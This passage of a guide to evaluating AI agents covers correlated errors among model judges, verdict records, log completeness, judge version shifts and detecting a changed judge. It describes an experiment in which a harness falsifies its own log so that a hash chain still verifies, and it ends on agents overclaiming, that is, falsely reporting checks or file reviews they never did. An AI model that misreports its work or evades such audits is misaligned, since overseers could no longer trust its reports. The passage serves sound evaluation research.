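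Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. When $n$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average error is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+(n-1)r)$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges, gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five judges with correlation $r = 0.6$ are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/r$, or about 1.7.

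Measured correlations between models' errors are often high. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

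Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that each had labels from 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels of models each choose the better of two responses on the same 400 items.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
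|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The table shows that a panel's effective number, which describes how much independent evidence it provides, is a poor guide to its accuracy. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.4 but were more accurate together than any other panel, because each was right so often. Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors, which partly explains the ten-judge panel's low score. Using models from different companies did not make the errors independent, as the leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within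 Google's Gemini family.

The panels beat their average member in most cases, so voting offers some protection for a team that cannot tell which judge is best. A team with labels can identify the best judge and may do as well using it alone. Kohli's best single model scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel's 72.0%, and on another dataset it beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. None of these panels judged agents' episodes, where all the judges would also lack any information missing from the record.

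Counting every vote as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence further. If ten judges each score 100 items, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 items. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items and tested each sample for a difference twice, once counting votes and once counting items. For one type of question, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when they counted votes. An evaluator should therefore first average the judges' votes on each episode, then calculate the uncertainty across episodes.

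Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Disagreement is more useful for finding errors, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items that split the panel. A team can send more of the disputed episodes to people, but the human labels are then no longer a random sample. Most uses of PPI in AI evaluation require a random sample, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

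Weighting can fix this if the team chooses the sampling rates itself. If people label half of the disputed episodes and one in twenty of the unanimous ones, each label on a disputed episode should count for two episodes and each label on a unanimous one for twenty. If they label no unanimous episodes, weighting cannot recover the errors that all the judges share.

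## What to record with each verdict

A judge's sensitivity and specificity describe one configuration of that judge. Without a record of which configuration produced a batch of verdicts, nobody can tell which error rates to use in correcting them. Other readers need more than the configuration, such as a developer who disputes a single verdict months later or a manager who wants to know whether "achieved" means that the agent also followed the rules.

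Brandes argues that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the status, see its limits, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. From these four requirements Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer. To justify each question, Brandes imagines a record that answers only the other nine and asks whether the reader can still do all four things. Brandes wrote the list with an existing record format in view and does not claim that it is the only possible one.

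### A record for one refund

The agent paid the refund on order 1042 without an identity check. The case would be less clear if the agent had asked the customer for a name and postcode, which matched the order, but had never called the shop's identity service. In this version, two annotators disagree on whether that counts as verification, and a third decides.

| Question | Needed to | Entry |
|---|---|---|
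| 1. What was claimed, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The support team claims that episode 317 achieved the refund request with no rule broken |
| 2. Why was it not already settled? | Explain, limit | The annotators split over whether a matching name and postcode verify identity |
| 3. On what material? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Request; trajectory; delivery record (19 February); payment ledger (one refund of $40 to the original card, 3 March); identity service's own log for 3 March (no lookup) |
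| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Third annotator, adjudicator version "panel 2": rubric 1.4, February training cases, agent's name and automated verdicts hidden |
| 5. Under which rule, and how applied? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Refund policy 3 and rubric 1.4, which accepts only a lookup in the identity service. Amount, card and date met the policy |
| 6. What status, where and for how long? | All four | Achieved with a rule broken, for this episode in the March evaluation, until superseded |
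| 7. What does it not establish? | Limit | That the customer was an impostor, or that the agent usually skips the check |
| 8. What must stay true? | Limit, challenge | The identity service's log for 3 March is complete |
| 9. Can it be re-derived? | Re-derive | Yes for the ledger and log checks. The annotator's reading of the conversation cannot be repeated exactly, so the written reason is attached |
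| 10. How can it be challenged? | Challenge | Send evidence of a lookup or an exemption to the evaluation lead; a different annotator will decide |

The record also needs an identifier, the time of the decision, the time of writing, and the identifier of any record it replaces. The two times matter because an explanation written weeks later may be a rationalisation. One of Brandes's automatic checks therefore flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision.

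Most refunds don't need all ten answers. If nothing was unsettled, Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough. When a program returns a plain pass, it is usually enough to record the verdict, the adjudicator version and a pointer to the saved end state.

### What an adjudicator version consists of

The fourth entry above identifies a panel version. A version's components depend on the type of adjudicator, but the aim is always to list anything that could change the verdict on the same episode.

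| Adjudicator | What to record |
|---|---|
| Program | Commit (the identifier of the exact state of the code); version of the test set, gold state or requirements; versions of the libraries it uses |
| People | Rubric version; training and example cases; information hidden from them; number of annotators per episode; rule for settling disagreements |
| Model | Exact snapshot and provider; full prompt and rubric; sampling settings and reasoning limit; tools and permissions; rule for shortening long records; number of runs and rule for combining them |
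| Combination | All of the above for each part, the order in which they run, and which one prevails |

When the judge is a model, teams easily leave out its smaller settings. A record listing only "gpt-4.1-mini" would not show how Im's judge shortened tool results or counted split decisions. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically saves many of these settings, including the prompt, the length limits, the order in which the judge saw two answers, and the versions of the main software packages.

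Even the model's name and weights may not be enough. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, notes that the same weights can give different results through different providers or versions of the software that runs them. The format therefore records how the evaluator accessed the model, and it also records whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an outside party. The list of fields in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a compromise, though. It requires the version of the evaluation software but accepts "unknown", and the version of the software running the model is optional.

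Some verdicts cannot be re-derived even from a complete record. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies can update closed models without notice and eventually retire them, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, which several benchmarks used as a judge. A team that depends on such a judge should save its full output for each episode, including every run if it combines several. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, used the median of three scores from a model judge for one group of tasks. They later wanted to know how much the second and third scores mattered, but had saved the separate scores for only 79 of 131 results.

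### What a check of the record can find

A team with thousands of records will want software to check them. Brandes separates four properties, only one of which such software can decide.

*Conformance* means that the required fields exist, are not empty, and agree with each other. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible reviewer" fills the challenge field, but it would fit any decision, and only a reader would notice that. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which requires evidence from outside the record. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and faithful, even if the decision was wrong, because a good record lets somebody find the mistake.

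Brandes tested conformance on 164 defective records, each made by adding one defect to one of three invented records. The most basic check validated each record against a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have.

| Defect | Records | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| Required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left empty | 60 | 0 |
| Field required in that domain deleted | 23 | 0 |
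| Two fields contradict each other, or one cites missing evidence | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the remaining 113. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, and the split between 51 and 113 reflects only how many defects of each type Brandes made. The records that got through are more informative. Schema validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. All four checks accepted a record in which Brandes had falsely changed a split vote to a unanimous one. Only a comparison with another source, such as the annotation platform's log, would expose the change.

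In another case the record was true, but the decision-maker had misapplied the rule. The rule covered changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began, and the dates in the record showed that this change was made earlier. This record also passed all four checks. A reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would find the error, and the record lists where to send the objection.

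Real records have similar gaps. Brandes examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms give their reasons for restricting content. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. That count is approximate because a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". That entry would pass a check for empty fields, so making a field compulsory does not ensure that it contains useful information.

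### Why a log cannot prove that it is complete

Neither the identity service's own log nor the trajectory contains a lookup. The refund record cites the log because the *harness*, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, normally writes the trajectory. An entry missing from the trajectory could mean that the agent made no lookup or that the harness failed to record one.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that an agent and the team running it write the only log, and that the log shows one refund. The agent may have made only that refund, or it may have made a second one that was not logged. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. A definite verdict on whether the agent made another refund would therefore be wrong in one of the cases, and the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

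A signature or a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before, can show that nobody has altered the log's entries since they were written. Neither can reveal an action that was never logged, because both remain valid without it.

Such a claim therefore needs a record from a second source that the audited party does not control, such as a payment provider or a mail gateway. When the violation is an omission, like the missing identity check, the record that should contain the event must also be complete for that period. If the identity service had lost its log for 3 March, the refund would still count as achieved, but whether the agent broke the rule would be undetermined.

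A second record can also reveal a gap without explaining it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log shows three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth.

The proof assumes that the second writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on real agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. They then made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain they had added to the harness verified all 28 logs.

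Logs can also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so the end state was unaffected. But an adjudicator using the log to judge the agent's behavior would have had an incomplete account, with no sign that anything was missing.

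Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs that ran. Using rules fixed before the logs existed, they compared the ledger with the harness's logs and found 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading is a poor substitute for this comparison, since Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones in a similar test without the ledger. The researchers controlled the ledger in these tests. A company that runs both the agent and the ledger would have to put them under separate teams to give outsiders much reason to trust the comparison.

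### Superseding a verdict

Suppose the shop decides in June that policy 3 had always allowed a name and postcode. The March verdict is then wrong and should become "achieved". The evaluators should write a new record that marks the old one as superseded, and keep both. If they overwrite the old verdict, readers of the March report won't be able to reproduce its success rate from the data, or tell whether the agent, the rule or the data changed. If the shop instead adopts policy 4 for future refunds, the March verdict stands, because it was made under policy 3.

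DISCERN, a benchmark that tests AI agents on 203 scientific tasks, shows how this works on a larger scale. Many of the tasks contain a planted fault in the data or a trap in the analysis. For results that code can check, a program first compares the agent's output with a reference solution. A separate language model then grades the same files again. If the two grades differ, a person decides between them, and the ruling is recorded in a ledger. The person checks the model's stated reason against the rubric, because the model sometimes adds requirements that aren't there.

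Huang and colleagues later found a mistake in the step that converts these grades into scores. A missing flag had caused 34 tasks with planted problems to be scored as if they had none. The correction changed 70 of 612 task scores and 23 of the 48 averages, each of which covers one model in one scientific field. Nobody had to rerun an agent or reread a transcript, because the grades and task descriptions were on file. A dated ledger lists the old totals, the corrected rule and every change. The records were incomplete, so Huang and colleagues had to reconstruct some early human rulings from the final totals. They keep these in a separately labelled ledger so that nobody mistakes them for the original notes.

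Evaluation software can keep old scores by default, which is safer than replacing them. When Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies a new scorer to a saved run, it adds the new scores beside the old ones unless the user chooses to overwrite them, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*.

Labelling each score with the adjudicator version that produced it lets readers tell old scores from new ones after the adjudicator changes. ROSE is a metric in which a language model judges whether a database query answers a user's question. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) label every score with the judge's name and release month, so "o3-2504" means OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Old scores keep their original label when the default judge changes. A new model can become the default only if it beats the current one on all four measures of agreement with expert labels on 585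 queries. The score label doesn't include the prompt or the acceptance criteria, so a team that edits either would need to add a version number for it.

The record should also include the rubric's version. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report their results under version 0.92 of CRED, their classification of research errors, and expect it to be revised over time, as the International Classification of Diseases has been. If a later version adds a type of error that models often miss, measured recall will fall even though the models are unchanged. To compare two models scored under different versions, someone would have to rescore their saved outputs under the same version.

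## What happens when a model judge is replaced or updated

An agent's score can change just because the evaluators changed the judge. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, reports that a run from March scored 80.39% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. By July the developers had lost access to that judge, so they re-scored the same run with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and got 77.27%. The new judge was stricter, often for good reasons. For example, it checked that files existed, where the old judge had accepted the agent's claim that they did. The developers note that their later scores are therefore somewhat low compared with baselines scored by the old judge.

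Comparing individual verdicts can help explain why a score changed after a judge was replaced. The new score alone does not show whether the new judge is more accurate, has different biases, does worse on one kind of task, or returns answers that the software reads differently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They also found that upgrading a judge does not reliably make it more accurate. On one dataset of human-labelled comparisons, moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion version raised accuracy from 46% to 62%, but successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can still disagree on up to 40% of pass-or-fail decisions.

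### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge version $v$ as a function that turns an item $x$ into a score:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\bigl(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and $g_v$ converts the total into the reported score. An update can change any of the three.

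In a hypothetical example, a judge scores two rewritten onboarding guides for accuracy and clarity, and the pass mark is 6.5. Guide A gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and guide B gets 5 and 9.

| Judge | Setting | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Weights 0.7 and 0.3, $b$ = 0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Shifted scale | $b$ rises to 1 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed order | Weights become 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
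| Lost resolution | $g$ becomes almost flat | 7 | 7 |

If only the scale has shifted, the evaluators can *calibrate*, here by subtracting 1 from every new score. If the order has changed, no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two guides with the same old score can now have different scores. The evaluators then have to *rescore* the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives almost everything a 7, calibration can't recover the differences between items, and the evaluators should *withhold* the judge.

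Nobody can read the criteria and weights directly from a model, so Zhang and Yang infer the type of change from the scores. Real updates can combine all three types.

### Three replacements with frozen weights

To rule out unannounced updates, Zhang and Yang used two models with downloadable weights and fixed the exact version of each. The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions, whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool, which represents the work a judge would score after deployment. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

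| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Pairs tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

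The newer version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one, although many teams assume that newer judges are stricter. The shift was about the same size on the anchors and the pool, and the new version was better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones.

It is uncertain whether Gemma 4 is stricter or more lenient than Gemma 3 overall, because the confidence interval for the average shift across the pool includes zero. Although the average shift was small, Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third. A single correction would therefore make the mismatch between the two versions worse for one of these groups. Gemma 4 tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges, so it was probably the best judge available, but its scores could not be used to continue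 the old series.

After the update, Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its counts separated the clean anchors from the flawed ones better than its predecessor's had. It failed at turning its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the lost spread in scores, and the same version's scores did not cluster this way on 48 code-review items. A judge's reliability therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and type of work.

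The 59% figure for Mistral needs some care because 86% of pairs were tied, so the software's tie-breaking rule largely determined which proposals made the new top 30%. In addition, 38% of the old version's top 30% changed when it scored the same pool twice. Zhang and Yang later compared all three replacements on the 220 proposals that every judge had scored. Between 34% and 52% of the top set changed, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than when one version scored the pool twice (14 points more for Mistral).

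A new version might also differ from the old one because it knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by less than 0.15 SD, and irrelevant facts had about as much effect as relevant ones. The facts came from a model and omitted most of the defects that reviewers had found, so an expert's notes might have narrowed the gap more.

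### Auditing a new judge before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls, in which both versions score the same anchors. The evaluators make three checks, in this order:

1. **Resolution.** If the new version gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or the separation between clean and flawed ones is below 0.30, withhold it.
2. **Order.** Have each version score the anchors more than once. If the old and new rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree with its own repeats, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
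3. **Scale.** If more than 10% of the anchors move across the pass mark, calibrate the scores on the anchors.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so they tested them on two more pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model. They concluded that both new judges were usable after calibration.

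For the GPT pair, that conclusion rests on the resolution and scale checks, but the order check contradicts it. On a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order, the two versions scored 0.85 with each other, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 with itself and GPT-5.5 scored 0.92. Under the published rule, a team should rescore. All three open-weight replacements also fail the order check, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a shift in scale. A pure shift in scale may therefore be rare, and teams that use a judge to rank agents should expect to rescore.

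Anchors can also misstate the size of a change. They overstated Gemma's average shift and understated GPT's. On the pool, GPT's average shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark. Calibrating on the anchors reduced that share to 19%. The researchers found that about 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if they include both clean and flawed items, but they recommend a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold.

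All of this evidence comes from written proposals and a small set of code reviews. Agent episodes have an end state, and a judge that can check it, for example by looking up a refund in the ledger, might vary less between versions, but nobody has shown that it does. Many judges of episodes also return only a pass or a fail, so a shift in scale appears as a change in sensitivity and specificity.

### Whether agreement with people reveals a change

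Most teams choose a judge by how well it agrees with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether that measure also shows when the judge has changed, in an audit that recorded its hypotheses before data collection began. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, in most cases three times each. The audit measured five version changes on 977 Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000.

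All five judge changes in the audit shifted the average score, and four also clearly changed the judge's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements. These results refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which an update makes a judge harsher or more lenient while its agreement with people stays the same.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation with human scores |
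|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

The result depends on the measure of agreement. Weighted kappa drops when one rater is consistently harsher than another, while a correlation ignores any constant difference. Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the human scores. A team that monitored only the correlation would have seen almost no change in any of the five cases.

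Measuring the shift directly is simpler. In simulations with these scores, re-scoring the same 20 essays under both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays also removed the false 133-point decline on average, although any one calibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

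Calibration did much less for individual essays. Nova Lite was one of the harshest judges, and with a pass mark of 600 it failed 56% of all the essays although the human score was a pass. After calibration this fell to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. About a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. (The human scores came from essay-marking websites that do not say who marked what, so some of the errors may be theirs.)

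All the models ran on one cloud platform, so the audit cannot separate changes in a model from changes in the software that serves it. During the study, the provider also withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli discovered this by regularly re-scoring 12 fixed essays to detect hidden changes.

### Why a pinned judge still varies

Evaluators often try to prevent these problems by *pinning* the judge, which means always calling the same version, and by setting its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at zero it should always take the most probable one. In theory, the same input then always produces the same verdict.

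Pinning a judge to a fixed version does not always make its verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) reports running four pinned judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. In two of the three tests, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. The *flip rate*, the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same item, varied by judge and benchmark, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's figure may be too low, because the platform might have returned some stored answers instead of running the model again.

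The flips were concentrated in a minority of items. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of items. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, for an overall flip rate of 4.9%. Most of these items are probably close calls.

Ayyagari did not test the causes but lists three likely ones from earlier research. First, computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change a total, and that order can depend on which other customers' requests the provider processes at the same time. Second, in some models, those other requests can also affect which parts of the network handle an input. Third, the provider may send requests to different types of hardware. Any of these can produce a tiny numerical difference, which is enough to change a close verdict.

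The noise largely averages out over many items. If the flip rate is $f$ and flips on different episodes are independent, the difference between two pass rates from the same judge on the same $N$ episodes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{f/N}$$

If re-scoring flips 5% of verdicts, the standard error of the change in the score is 2.2 percentage points for 100 episodes and 0.7 for 1,000. A three-point drop could therefore easily be noise with 100 episodes, but is very unlikely to be noise with 1,000.

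Rankings are less stable when models have similar scores. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, but with Sonnet 4.5, the top three changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 changed the ranking more than a typical re-run of either version did, so pinning the judge's version still removes a source of variation. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing all the scores, though repeated runs reduce only the noise and not the judge's bias.

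### Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

A team can audit a new judge only if it knows the judge has changed. If a provider updates the judge model without telling the team, the team sees only a falling average score and may roll back an agent that hasn't gotten worse. Li designed a method for telling whether the judge or the agent has changed.

A main monitor tracks the scores on new work and raises an alarm when quality seems to have dropped. It uses prediction-powered inference to combine a cheap judge's scores on everything with a stronger judge's scores on a sample. The stronger judge also regularly re-scores a random item from an anchor set, whose items and human labels never change. A worse agent cannot affect these scores, so if they move away from the human labels by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

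To decide what is more than chance, Li uses a betting process. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each anchor that the judge has become harsher. All scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives an anchor $y$ and people gave it $h$, the rescaled gap is $g = (y-h+1)/2$, which is 0.5 when they agree. Let $q_0$ be the average gap when monitoring began. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by

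$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

The stake $\lambda$ may depend only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler cannot win on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient.

With $R$ scoring criteria there are $2R$ gamblers. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$, the alarm sounds when any of them reaches $2R/\alpha$ dollars. For five criteria and a 10% risk, the threshold is 10/0.1 = $100.

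Suppose the judge and the people agreed on average at the start, so $q_0$ is 0.5. An update then makes the judge harsher by 0.2, so the gap falls to 0.4. With a constant stake of 1 and no noise, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.1, and the gambler passes $100 at the 49th anchor. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five new episodes, the alarm comes after 245 new episodes.

Meanwhile the harsher scores also make the agent look worse. Say that the main monitor sounds a false alarm after 200 episodes, before the anchors have revealed the change. Li therefore adds a *guard window* of $W$ items, during which the team waits before blaming the agent. There are three possible verdicts:

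- **None:** neither alarm sounds.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or no more than $W$ items after it.
- **System:** the main alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm does not sound within the next $W$ items.

With a window of 50, the anchor alarm at 245 arrives in time and the verdict is "judge", but with a window of 20 the team would wrongly blame the agent. If the judge re-scored an anchor only once every 20 episodes, the alarm would come after 980 episodes, and even a window of 300 would be too short. When both alarms sound within the window, the verdict is "judge" because the main alarm is no longer reliable, but the agent may also have become worse.

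Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, made from people's ratings of chatbot answers, with the change at item 300. With 200 anchors and re-scoring every five items, the method detected the silent replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge in 60 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and re-scoring every 20 items, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set and more frequent re-scoring. The method never attributed this change to the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor is designed to react only to falling scores.

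A stricter judge is a better test of the method. When Li gave the original judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, it was correct in all 120 runs with the longer window.

The usual alternative is a z-test on recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting process. Each z-test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and that risk accumulates over hundreds of tests.

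Li's method is weaker at detecting a worse product. In the first dataset, it detected a real decline in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and wrongly attributed it to the judge in 2. Using the method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

### When the agent changes and the judge does not

A fixed judge's error rates can change when the agent it grades changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares 15 evaluators on 1,106 expert-labelled trajectories from four web agents. One GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of the failed trajectories, depending on the agent. Part of the difference arose because the agents failed on different tasks. But on the same tasks, all 15 evaluators were more likely to pass a failed trajectory from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, than one from the other agents, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. They passed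 failed trajectories from the weakest agent, Llama 3.3 70B, 6.7 points less often.

A team that improves its agent may therefore get more false passes from the same judge. Li's method would not detect this, because the judge would score the old anchors as before and the main monitor flags only declines. The team should add labelled episodes from each new version of the agent to the anchor set. These should form a separate batch with its own starting average, since mixing them with the old episodes would move the average even if the judge had not changed.

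### A procedure for changing judges

The safest time to prepare is while the old judge is still available. A changeover could run as follows:

1. **Build the anchor set.** Choose saved episodes that the judge's prompt was not tuned on. Include clear successes, clear failures, correct refusals and borderline cases from every current agent, and have people label them. Twenty may reveal a large shift, but a small one can take 100 or more.
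2. **Re-score the anchors with both judges.** Run each judge at least five times to measure its own noise. Save every verdict.
3. **Decide whether to withhold, rescore or calibrate.** Read some of the episodes on which the judges disagree, since the new one may be right. Measure its sensitivity and specificity afresh for each agent.
4. **Overlap the two judges.** Have both score the same new episodes for a while, or a random sample if the cost is too high. This tests the decision on current work, where the shift may be larger than on the anchors.
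5. **Report both versions and keep the old series.** Publish both scores for the overlap, each with its version label, and leave the earlier scores as they were.
6. **Keep checking.** Continue to re-score the anchors on a schedule, and relabel them if the rubric changes.

In this constructed example, the judges overlap in June:

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 72% | 75% | |
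| New judge | | 70% | 73% |

A chart that joined the old judge's June score to the new judge's September score would show a fall from 75% to 73%, although the pass rate rose three points under each judge. Adding five points to the September score would convert it to the old judge's scale only if the difference between the judges had stayed the same since June. A team that needs one continuous line should re-score the saved March episodes with the new judge and publish the result as a separate series.

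If the old judge is no longer available, the overlap is impossible. The new judge can still re-score episodes for which the team saved the old verdicts, as OneDayAgent did with its March run. Without saved episodes, the team has to start a new series and leave a gap between it and the old one.

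## What agents say they did, compared with the record

Most agents end an episode with a message about what they did. This closing report is the simplest form of self-grading, and often the only part of the episode that a user reads. (Researchers sometimes ask an agent for a probability of success instead.)

An *overclaim* is an agent's statement about its work that the record of the episode contradicts. Overclaiming is different from failing the task. If an agent refunds order 1042 correctly but falsely writes that it verified the customer's identity, it has overclaimed even though the customer has the money. If the refund call fails and the agent writes "The refund did not go through", the task has failed but the report is true.

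### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest controlled test, OverclaimBench, which consists of five file-review tasks. In each task, an agent must review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code, one a set of 240 mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. The agent must explain how it scoped its review, and nothing in the prompts pressures it to claim success. The eight proprietary models in the test can each hold all of a task's files at once, so a lack of room does not explain any files they skip.

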